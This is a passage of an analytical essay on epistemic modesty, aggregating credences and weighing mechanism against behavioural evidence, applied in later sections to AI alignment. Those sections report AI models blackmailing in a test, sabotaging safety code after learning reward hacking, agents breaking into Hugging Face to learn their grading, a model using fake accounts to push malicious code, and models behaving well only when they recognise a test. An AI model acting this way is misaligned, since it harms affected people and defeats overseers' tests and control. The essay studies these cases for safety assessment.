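### Budgets and beliefs

Worldview diversification resembles keeping independent impressions separate. The staff of an animal welfare bucket can judge grants by that worldview's standards without adjusting their views towards the AI team's. Whoever sets the overall budget can then use their assessments, just as someone forming an all-things-considered credence can use independent impressions. Averaging everyone's credences first would hide what each team thought.

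The resemblance ends once the funder divides the money. Forecasters can compare a credence with what happens, but a budget is a decision that also depends on how quickly returns diminish, which grants are available and what the donors want. In the first table, a funder with only a 10% credence in worldview B did best by giving it 97% of the money. A funder who was certain which worldview was right could still support several organisations within it.

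AI safety's roughly one-third share of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025 doesn't mean its staff had a one-third credence in any particular claim. Someone who treated the share as a forecast and moved their own credence towards it would be deferring to an opinion nobody had expressed. Berger's letter is more useful for adjusting a credence. He writes that people who expected human-level AI to arrive soon have made much more accurate predictions than he has, and that continued fast progress increasingly looks to him like the default.

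## The 2017 dispute over epistemic modesty

Berger gave extra weight to colleagues who had forecast AI better than he had. In most disagreements people have no such record to compare, and in autumn 2017 two writers gave opposite advice about these cases. Gregory Lewis, a doctor by training who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued that people should trust their own conclusions much less. Yudkowsky attacked that kind of advice in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*.

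The 2017 dispute was about *epistemic modesty*, the practice of basing a belief on what other people think and how reliable one is compared with them, instead of on the arguments one finds most convincing.

### Counting oneself once

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one *epistemic peer*, someone equally likely to judge the question correctly. His main argument is based on symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After discussing every reason either can think of, Adam still says 80% and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because each believes the other is missing something about the leaves, and both know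 that they are right equally often.

This seems to waste what Adam knows about leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects that knowledge. If Adam accepts 60% and then moves back up because the leaves look like an oak's, he counts the leaves twice.

Averaging works better with more people. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so an average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of a single guess. Mistakes that everyone shares, like those of Kahneman's curriculum team, don't average out. When some people are better judges than others, Lewis gives the better judge more weight, and sometimes all of it, just as someone who has seen an atomic clock has nothing more to learn from their sundial.

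Amateurs often have a story about why the experts are wrong. Lewis asks these amateurs, "How are you better?" Political bias may well distort economics, but an amateur economist probably has political biases too, and knows less economics. Someone who thinks they have found new evidence should predict what the experts would conclude from it, then show it to them and check the prediction.

Modesty can also lead to double counting. Suppose Adam's credence is 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% in deference to him. If Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages all three, he gets 60% instead of 53%, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis's remedy, like Salamon and Rayhawk's, is to label the two kinds of credence. He thought people should usually publish their credence "by my lights" and keep their all-things-considered credence private. The labels also let people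 keep developing theories they think are probably wrong, so a modest community can still produce new ideas.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had discussed the essay with Lewis, challenged him to state credences on some hard cases. Lewis gave 10% to the existence of God, 0.5% to the resurrection of Jesus and one in a million to extrasensory perception. His reasoning about God shows how much judgement goes into deferring to others. He largely discounted the fact that most people believe in God, because they didn't form the belief independently. He also discounted the fact that most philosophers of religion believe, because believers may be more likely to enter the field. These adjustments are sensible, but someone else applying epistemic modesty could have made different ones. Lewis conceded that choosing and weighting experts begins to look like an inside view.

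### When institutions fail

Yudkowsky accepts some deference. He thinks hardly anyone should expect to outguess the short-term price of a heavily traded share, because anybody who spots an error in the price can make money by correcting it. If the share were obviously too cheap, a fund manager would already have bought it and pushed the price up.

Few other institutions work like this. Nobody can easily bet against a single overpriced house, so its price can stay too high even if many people know better. Someone who understands a disease better than a hospital's doctors can't walk in and earn millions by saving more patients. Yudkowsky groups the causes of such failures under three headings:

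- The people making a decision don't benefit from getting it right.
- Some people have information that others lack and have no reliable way to check.
- Everyone is stuck in a bad *Nash equilibrium*, a situation that nobody can improve for themselves by changing their own behaviour alone. Scientists might all dislike a journal, for example, but keep submitting to it because employers value it.

Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. A friend suggested that the bank might have good reasons that outsiders couldn't see. Yudkowsky thought that poor incentives explained the policy well enough, and that nobody had managed to say what the hidden reasons might be.

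*Book review* (November 2017) describes the book as a middle course between excessive respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. Yudkowsky did warn against cynicism in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he wrote that a sloppy thinker will find inadequacy every time they look for it, even among the physicists who study the Higgs boson.

He himself deferred selectively. He once spent two months writing a lesson on the *sunk cost fallacy*, the habit of sticking with a bad plan because of what one has already spent on it, although Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons. At the time he had the more impressive reputation for teaching such things, so a rule of following the person with the better visible record would have favoured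 him. One anecdote can't show that such rules usually fail, but it shows that he preferred to learn from experience whose judgement to trust on which questions.

### Can modesty be consistent?

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody applies modesty consistently. Someone had suggested to him that people should treat their brains as randomly assigned receivers, with no reason to think their own is better than average. He asked why this person didn't believe in God, since most receivers indicate that God exists. The person answered, "just no". Yudkowsky replied that if people may say that about God, he could say it about interpretations of quantum mechanics. Counting only the views of leading scientists doesn't solve the problem, because a believer can count only the views of priests.

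A second example concerns dreams. Suppose people are dreaming in a third of the moments when they think they are awake. Someone who considered only that fact would have to give a 33% chance to being asleep now. But a person who is awake has a lot of other evidence, and the fact that dreamers don't notice they lack it is no reason to ignore it. Yudkowsky thought advocates of modesty made the same mistake when they told people to consider only that they trusted their own methods, as cranks also do, and to ignore what those methods were.

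This is a good objection to the random-receiver theory but a weaker one against Lewis, who lets people use any evidence about their own reliability and asks them for it ("How are you better?"). He also gives God's existence a 10% credence rather than a "just no", although he reached that figure by deciding whose opinions to discount.

Yudkowsky suspected that modesty appealed to people partly for emotional reasons. One was *anxious underconfidence*, a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. He described an aspiring company founder who wanted to practise for three months before applying for programming jobs, when a single interview would have been a quick test. Another was *status regulation*, the urge to put down anyone who seems to be claiming a higher rank than they have. He noticed that people were often accused of overconfidence for aiming unusually high, but rarely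 of underconfidence for aiming too low.

He put this after his other arguments because a belief can be correct even if people hold it for bad reasons. It is also unclear which error is more common. A reader replied that society rewards confidence, for example in job interviews and in founders seeking investment. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* quotes a review of experiments on how people use information from others. People gave it too little weight in 45 studies and too much in four. That supports Lewis's view of people in general, but Yudkowsky was mainly describing the ambitious people who came to him for advice, who may be different.

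### The argument over track records

In those comments Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky needed to be true. Experts must fail fairly often in ways that a careful outsider could improve on, and outsiders must be able to tell which cases these are. Yudkowsky meant his theory of incentives to help with the second, but Lewis doubted that it did, because experts made less accurate by a bad incentive may still be more accurate than an outsider. For example, a drug company wants its trials to look good whether or not its drug works, but having a drug that works is still the easiest way to achieve that.

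Lewis compared the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who occasionally win big but usually lose. Suppose claims that experts reject turn out true 10% of the time, but 30% of the time when a certain contrarian backs them. A researcher might sensibly investigate that contrarian's ideas, but someone who simply believed them would be wrong 70% of the time.

Both sides appealed to Yudkowsky's record. One of his defenders thought he and his circle had done very well, while Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. Lewis found the book's two main examples weak, because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about Japan from a recognised authority and the other example was a treatment tried on only one person. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions fail. Shulman said Yudkowsky had looked closely at physicists' arguments before endorsing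 the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics but hadn't taken the same care with nutrition.

The success on AI looks more important now than it did in 2017, because concern about very powerful and dangerous AI has since become mainstream. But it is still only one success, and the commenters had not agreed on a list of predictions to score.

### What philosophers say about peers

Philosophers had already been arguing about Adam and Beatrice's problem for about a decade. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defended the *equal-weight view*, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He imagined that you and a friend, equally good judges of horse races, watch the same finish and disagree about which horse won. If you were 70% confident after each such disagreement that you were right, then after 100 of them you would expect to have been right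 about 70 times. Elga considered it absurd that you could conclude from this that you were the better judge, without ever checking a result.

David Christensen reached a similar position in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. He proposed a principle called *Independence*, which says that when assessing a peer's opinion on a question, one should set aside one's own reasoning about that question. Suppose two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first friend can't use the answer $43 as evidence that the second made a mistake, because they disagree about whether that answer is correct.

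Thomas Kelly objected that this neglects the evidence itself. *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (Kelly 2010) sets out his *total-evidence view*, on which the right response depends on both the original evidence and what each person made of it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one peer correctly says 20% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the fact that one of them reasoned well makes no difference. If they instead said 70% and 90%, they would settle on 80%, and Kelly doubted that averaging two mistakes could make a belief reasonable.

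Christensen agrees that the pair at 80% are being unreasonable, because they responded properly to the disagreement but haven't corrected their earlier mistakes. He also thinks the peer who began at 20% is right to move to about 50%, because the other's opinion is evidence, even though it happens to be misleading. The reply works, but Kelly is still right that agreement between peers doesn't excuse anyone from checking the evidence again.

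David Enoch raised a different objection in "Not just a truthometer", a 2010 paper that Yi (2024) lists among the *steadfast* views, which allow people to keep much of their confidence when peers disagree. A truthometer is an imaginary instrument that tends to give true readings. If two equally reliable thermometers show different temperatures, an observer should trust them equally. Enoch argued that people can't treat themselves as just another instrument, because they have to use their own judgement to decide how reliable every instrument is, including themselves. If Adam has concluded that the tree is an oak, Beatrice's denial gives him some reason to think she is mistaken. His reason is what he takes to be true about the tree, rather than the fact that the belief is his.

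People can use their own judgement to discover that it is unreliable, even though Enoch is right that they cannot step outside it. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, gives the example of lack of oxygen, which causes errors in people who feel clear-headed. Someone who learns that they are in this state, and that people in it get only one calculation in six right, should be about one-sixth confident in their answer, even if every step looks correct. It is harder to say how often disagreement with a peer is as informative as that.

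John Halstead pressed this point in the comments on Lewis's essay, using AI risk as one example. Halstead had found many AI researchers' arguments for dismissing the risk very weak, and asked why this shouldn't count against treating them as peers on the subject. Lewis answered that a person in this position should instead lose confidence in their own arguments, since otherwise a crank who disagrees with every mathematician could conclude that mathematicians are fools. Halstead replied that if someone denies an obvious truth, that is surely a reason to trust them less. Lewis accepted this for obvious truths, where nearly everyone else agrees, but the risk from AI isn't one of them.

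Elga's view gives Halstead more room than Lewis does to deny that someone who disagrees is a peer. Critics object that equal weight would force people to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial. Elga answered that in messy disputes, such as the one over abortion, the two sides usually disagree about many related questions too, so each may have reasons apart from the disputed question itself not to consider the other a peer. This makes the equal-weight view less demanding, but it also gives people a way to avoid applying it. Two people who disagree about how AI systems learn, how companies behave and how fast technology advances could both accept equal weight without ever revising their forecasts in response to each other's.

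Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many philosophers reject the equal-weight view, so, like Finney's majoritarianism, it seems to fail by its own standard. The problem remains, since philosophers have mostly responded negatively to views of this kind, according to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025). Lewis proposed being modest about everything except modesty, and admitted that this was inelegant. Christensen objects to such exemptions because philosophers are no more reliable about rationality than about other hard questions. He argues that someone can doubt modesty as a theory and still reasonably form beliefs in a modest way. The person short of oxygen should distrust their calculation whatever theory of rationality they hold. In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he admitted that he is slightly more confident in his own view than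 he should be by its standard.

### From several credences to one

Anyone who decides to count other people's opinions still needs a way of combining them. Suppose a researcher gives a claim 60% and two peers each give it 10%. The arithmetic mean is

(60% + 10% + 10%)/3 ≈ 27%.

The alternative is to convert each credence to odds, multiply the odds together and take the cube root, which gives the *geometric mean of odds*. The three odds are 3/2, 1/9 and 1/9, so

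∛(3/2 × 1/9 × 1/9) ≈ 0.26,

and odds of 0.26 to 1 are a credence of about 21%.

The geometric method handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose all three people see a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they average their credences arithmetically and then update, they get 52%, but if they update first and then average, they get 44%. With the geometric mean of odds, they get 44% either way. But a single person who says 0% brings the whole group to 0%.

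Usually the choice of peers matters more than the choice of formula:

| Whom the researcher counts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves and one peer at 10% | 35% | 29% |
| Themselves and two peers at 10% | 27% | 21% |
| The same three and two more colleagues at 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Themselves and twenty peers at 10% | 12% | 11% |

The two formulas differ by at most about six percentage points here, while the choice of peers moves the result from 11% to 40%. A researcher who counts only close colleagues can reach a much higher estimate than one who counts the wider field, although both follow Lewis's advice. The formula matters more when someone gives an extreme answer. If one person says 10% and another says 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.3%.

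Neither formula works when people have separate evidence, as with Jane and James's coin flips. An average can be too cautious even when the evidence is shared. Christensen describes two peers who consider the same evidence and reach 92% and 91%. Their near-agreement suggests that neither made a mistake, so both have reason to become more confident, and the first shouldn't drop to the average of 91.5%. Lewis accepted that simple averaging wasn't quite right and hoped that a better rule would give roughly the same results.

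### Whose record to score

This weighting depends on knowing how reliable people are. A month before Lewis's post, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, asked in *Impression track records* (2017) which of a person's two credences should go on their track record. She called the independent impression an "impression" and the all-things-considered credence a "belief".

She thought scoring impressions was probably better. Forming good impressions and combining other people's are different skills, so separate records would show who has which. People also tend to hide an impression that differs from their belief, because they suspect it is wrong and will make them look bad. A record is meant to help others decide how much weight to give each source, which is easier if they can see how good the source is on its own.

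Suppose most researchers give a claim 80%, and it turns out to be true. Ben's impression was 30%, but he deferred and reported 80%. Cara's impression was 70%, and she reported that. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Ben's reported belief scores 0.08 and Cara's 0.18, so Ben looks more reliable. If their impressions are scored instead, Ben gets 0.98 and Cara still gets 0.18. If this pattern held over many questions, a listener who already knew the majority view would learn something from Cara's reported belief but nothing from Ben's. A funder who only wanted a number to act on would still do better using Ben's.

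Grace suspected that keeping two records might be too much effort, since people hardly manage to keep one. A commenter on *Impression track records* also pointed out that even a first estimate draws on other people's earlier opinions about related questions.

Even with a good record of someone's impressions, a listener who looks only at the score can miss useful evidence. Lewis imagines a contrarian who is right 30% of the time about claims that experts usually reject correctly. The contrarian would score very badly if they gave each claim a 90% probability, but their support still raises the chance that a claim is true from 10% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of almost 4.

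## Models of the mechanism against evidence from behaviour and trends, 2017 to 2026

Lewis asked people who disagreed with experts how they were better placed to judge. They could answer that they understand how the thing they are judging works. In *Gears in Understanding*, Valentine (2017) tried to define this kind of understanding, using a picture of gears in a box.

A closed box has a gear sticking out at each end. Someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, and an onlooker has to guess which way the right one will turn. Joe looks inside and says "clockwise", which is some evidence, and it gets stronger if more people look and agree. Then the onlooker opens the box and sees, say, five gears meshed in a row. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the fifth must turn anticlockwise, like the first, which means either Joe is wrong or the onlooker has misread the mechanism.

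The onlooker now has a *gears-level model*, one whose parts constrain one another, so that changing one part has predictable effects on the rest. Valentine offers three tests for how far a model has this property:

1. If a prediction fails, how much else can one infer? With the box closed, a wrong guess reveals little more than whether the number of gears is odd or even. With it open, a wrong prediction points to a specific fault, such as a gear that slides along a track instead of turning.
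2. How hard is it to imagine that the model is right but one of its parts is different?
3. Could someone who forgot one part work it out from the others?

Suppose a pupil adds 25 and 18, and carries the 1 only because a teacher said to. The pupil gets the right answer but is deferring, and does badly on all three tests. They can easily imagine a different rule, and couldn't reconstruct this one after forgetting it.

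Valentine thought the second test protected people from social pressure, because no number of Joes can make "clockwise" fit the gears in the open box. That is true, but it doesn't tell the onlooker whether they or the Joes have misread the gears. Suppose the onlooker is 99.9% sure of having read the gears correctly (odds of 999 to 1), each Joe looked separately, and each report is three times as probable if the gear turns clockwise. Three reports reduce the odds to 999/27, or 37 to 1. Seven reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 2,187, so the onlooker should then think the Joes are probably right. Understanding the gears raises the number of dissenters needed to change someone's mind, but that number is still finite. Valentine also kept gears separate from accuracy, so a model can do well on the tests and be false.

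A gears-level model is a demanding kind of inside view. *Black-box evidence* comes from a system's outputs, track record or trend, and using it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside. It often supports an outside view, but the two aren't the same. Someone who tests one AI model a thousand times has black-box evidence about that model without using a reference class. (Both senses appear among the many meanings of "outside view" that Kokotajlo later listed.)

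### What understanding costs

John Wentworth (2019), in *Gears-Level Models Are Capital Investments*, compared the two approaches to ways of solving a maze. A solver can try paths until one works, or first look for a long chain of walls with a single gap that every route across must pass through. Suppose finding the gap takes an hour and cuts each later search from 20 minutes to 5. The time saved makes up for the hour after four searches, so looking for the gap is a waste of time for someone who has to cross the maze only once.

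Wentworth's main argument for gears-level models is that they still work when conditions change. In one experiment, groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but barely improved at predicting how other settings would perform. With a different ramp, they might have had to start again, whereas someone who had worked out the physics could reuse the same equations.

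Black-box methods are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people select for it. A company that keeps whichever advertisement gets the most clicks may end up with one that attracts people who never buy anything.

But black-box knowledge can be right even when nobody understands why. Wentworth's example is manioc, a root that some South American peoples prepared in long, apparently pointless steps. The Portuguese introduced it to Africa without the steps, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. The steps removed cyanide from the root, though the people who followed them didn't know the chemistry. Knowing the chemistry now allows chemists to check any new recipe or breed a safer plant.

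Forecasts based on black-box evidence are also easier to score. A forecaster who extrapolates a hundred trends gets a hundred results and an average Brier score, while an argument about how superintelligent AI will behave may yield only one prediction, about something that hasn't happened yet. In the talk *When Gears Go Wrong*, mr-hire, a LessWrong writer who mostly agrees with Wentworth, says that people in that community seldom ask whether gears-level models are worth the effort, and usually answer yes when they do.

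### A drug that should have worked and a trend that stopped

A detailed model can mislead because of what it omits. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly of a disturbed heart rhythm. They also had drugs that suppressed extra beats, so it made sense to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them against a placebo. Over ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances. Doctors could have checked every step of the original argument without discovering this danger, which the trial revealed by comparing deaths in the two groups.

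Trends fail when whatever was driving them runs out. Between 1990 and 2004, the clock speed of the fastest desktop processors doubled about every two years, from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Another ten years at that rate would have taken it past 100 gigahertz, but in 2014 the fastest chips ran at about 5 gigahertz. Engineers had been lowering the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the chips from overheating. Eventually they couldn't lower it much further because too much current would leak.

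The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after clock speed stopped rising, although until then its trend had looked no more reliable. Someone who understood the heat problem had a better chance of predicting which trend would stop first. But Intel, which understood the problem as well as anyone, had expected its chip design of that period to reach 10 gigahertz. Forecasters who model AI timelines face the same choice between extending a trend and modelling what drives it.

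### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In alignment, the best-known argument from mechanism is the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main steps are:

1. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it behaves well in training. They can't choose its motives directly.
2. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in training.
3. The motives that result are therefore hard to predict. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and produced people who enjoy ice cream.
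4. An AI much more powerful than people would act on whatever motives it had, and humanity would die as a side effect.
5. Engineers have to solve the problem while the AI is still too weak to resist them, because they won't survive a failure after that.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and the lack of evidence for it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They think a theory about how training works should make predictions about today's systems too, and that Yudkowsky and Soares make none that could turn out to be false. They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

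Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, including an AI that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such cases are rare and that all of these are recognisably human failings, which counts against a theory of alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with that suspicion, but they argue that nobody would believe it without specific evidence.

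They also offer a rival account of the mechanism. Natural selection can change only the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. This makes it more like human learning, in which people brought up to think that charging interest is immoral usually believe it. Against the fifth step, they argue that for a long time AIs will be hard to control but unable to take over, as Microsoft is now. Developers can find and fix problems during that time, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

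Critics replied under a copy of the essay on the EA Forum. One objected to the demand for empirical evidence, saying an argument can show that a danger follows from how a system works before anyone has observed it. As an example, another argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to behave well in training and pursue something else later, a much more capable AI presumably could too, even if today's models can't. The same critic complained that when experiments do produce such behaviour, people dismiss them as artificial. A third thought the argument about alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would also be dangerous.

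The comparison with cookies is weaker than it looks. People trust coworkers partly because of long experience with millions of them, very few of whom poisoned anyone. There is no such record for AIs that could harm people and get away with it. The theory of human motives is also hard to refute, because models learn from vast amounts of human writing and almost any misbehaviour has some human precedent.

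Likelihood ratios help assess the charge that the theory can't be tested. If a model would behave well in 95% of tests when training gives it roughly the motives its developers want, and in 90% when training gives it strange ones, a single bad result is twice as probable if the motives are strange. A good result is only 1.06 times as probable if they aren't. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently give one case of blackmail more weight than one pleasant conversation. But if the tests were independent and 97 out of 100 went well, the results together would favour ordinary motives by a factor of about 24. Someone who expects strange motives to stay hidden in nearly every test can avoid this conclusion, but then has to rely on the argument from mechanism alone. The essay's best point is that Yudkowsky and Soares never commit to such figures.

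Researchers can test parts of both accounts on current models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published four days before the essay, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. This counts against the claim that developers get what they train for. But the researchers largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which is the kind of fix Barnett and colleagues expect.

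One can accept their evidence and reject their conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The post appeared two days after the essay but wasn't a reply, since Hubinger had written the original for colleagues about a month earlier. The disagreement is over whether conditions will change too much for present evidence to remain a good guide. Developers can keep collecting evidence if AI improves gradually, but if it improves suddenly, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, most of the old evidence could become useless at once.

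Events in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation would grade them. Barnett and colleagues had named this type of cheating as one of the more plausible future risks but hadn't suggested it would happen on such a scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This could mean that developers are noticing problems and fixing them, or that the problems are growing faster than the fixes.

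### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines both kinds of evidence. One of its claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects their behaviour in general. Four grounds support the claim:

| Ground | How likely it makes hidden misalignment | Kind of evidence |
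|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Track record |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | Experiments on how training shapes models |
| The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely | Argument from mechanism |
| An assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely | Tests of the models themselves |

The combined strength of these four pieces of evidence depends on whether they are independent, as it does with people's opinions. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3 against hidden misalignment, together they would lower its odds by a factor of 81. But the first and last are evidence only if tests would have revealed the misalignment. If tests would not have revealed it, the other two lower the odds by a factor of only 9.

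Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because Anthropic had made them safe through training or safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence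 suggested.

A simple calculation shows why the reassurance may not carry over to stronger models. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model has to be able to cause one, it has to try, and nobody must stop it. Suppose the chance that a model is able is 1%, the chance that it would try if it were able is 10%, and the chance that nobody would stop it is 50%. Then the risk is

1% × 10% × 50% = 0.05%.

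If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do harm, the risk rises to 2.5%, fifty times as high, even if its motives and the safeguards are unchanged. The safeguards would probably work less well too, because a more capable model is better at getting around them. Evidence about motives would still be relevant to the next model if similar training produced similar motives, but evidence that a model is too weak to do harm has to be collected again for each new model.

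METR's reviews of another risk, that AI could automate research and development, give an idea of how quickly this can happen. In May METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, partly because that evidence relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR was persuaded instead by later signs that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models of July 15, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

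Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader who accepts METR's conclusion is therefore mostly deferring to METR, however detailed its reasoning was. Cotra argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

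### When a model recognises a test

Tests of behaviour are less informative if models can tell that someone is testing them. Suppose a well-aligned model passes a test 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or almost 5, in favour of alignment. Now suppose the misaligned model recognises 80% of tests and behaves as well as an aligned one in those. Its pass rate is

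0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%,

and the likelihood ratio falls to 95/80, or about 1.2. Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because the model may recognise those too. A failure remains informative, at 20% against 5%, so researchers can still learn more from bad results than from good ones. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes among the limitations of its case. Training can weaken tests even without such recognition, because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on the benchmarks.

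A test by the UK AI Security Institute led to a dispute of this kind. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or knew it was a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Only the first explanation implies that they would also behave better in ordinary use.

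Believing that something is a test can also make a model more dangerous. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after their testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. But most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to do anything similar. Four in 481 million and nine in 43 are both accurate counts, and anyone predicting how a model will behave with real internet access has to decide which count is based on more similar cases. The reference class problem therefore also affects behavioural evidence about a single company's models.

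### Looking inside the models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could show researchers some of the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. Researchers who saw only this explanation and the correct answer, 95, couldn't have known that the explanation was wrong.

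In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that such access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the training data also revealed the aim.

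Interpretability can also help researchers check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. In some cases the model misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on its suspicion that it was being tested, which the researchers couldn't have learned from the original results.

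These methods can fail in the same way as the theory behind the heart drugs. Researchers suppress only the patterns they have found, and a model may recognise tests in other ways. Suppressing a pattern may also interfere with something unrelated, so that the extra misbehaviour reflects damage to the model rather than its true motives. Researchers can check for such damage by suppressing random patterns of the same strength and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as much.

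## Why a field may want researchers to act on their own models

Even if interpretability is the most promising way to detect a misaligned model, that doesn't mean every alignment researcher should work on it. If they all did and it failed, nobody would have an alternative ready. Some writers conclude that researchers should follow their own models of a problem even when well-informed colleagues disagree, so that the field tries more approaches. Philosophers of science were studying how to divide research effort before alignment existed as a field.

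### Ten researchers and two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance, so they all use them, and they "are still working on the problem".

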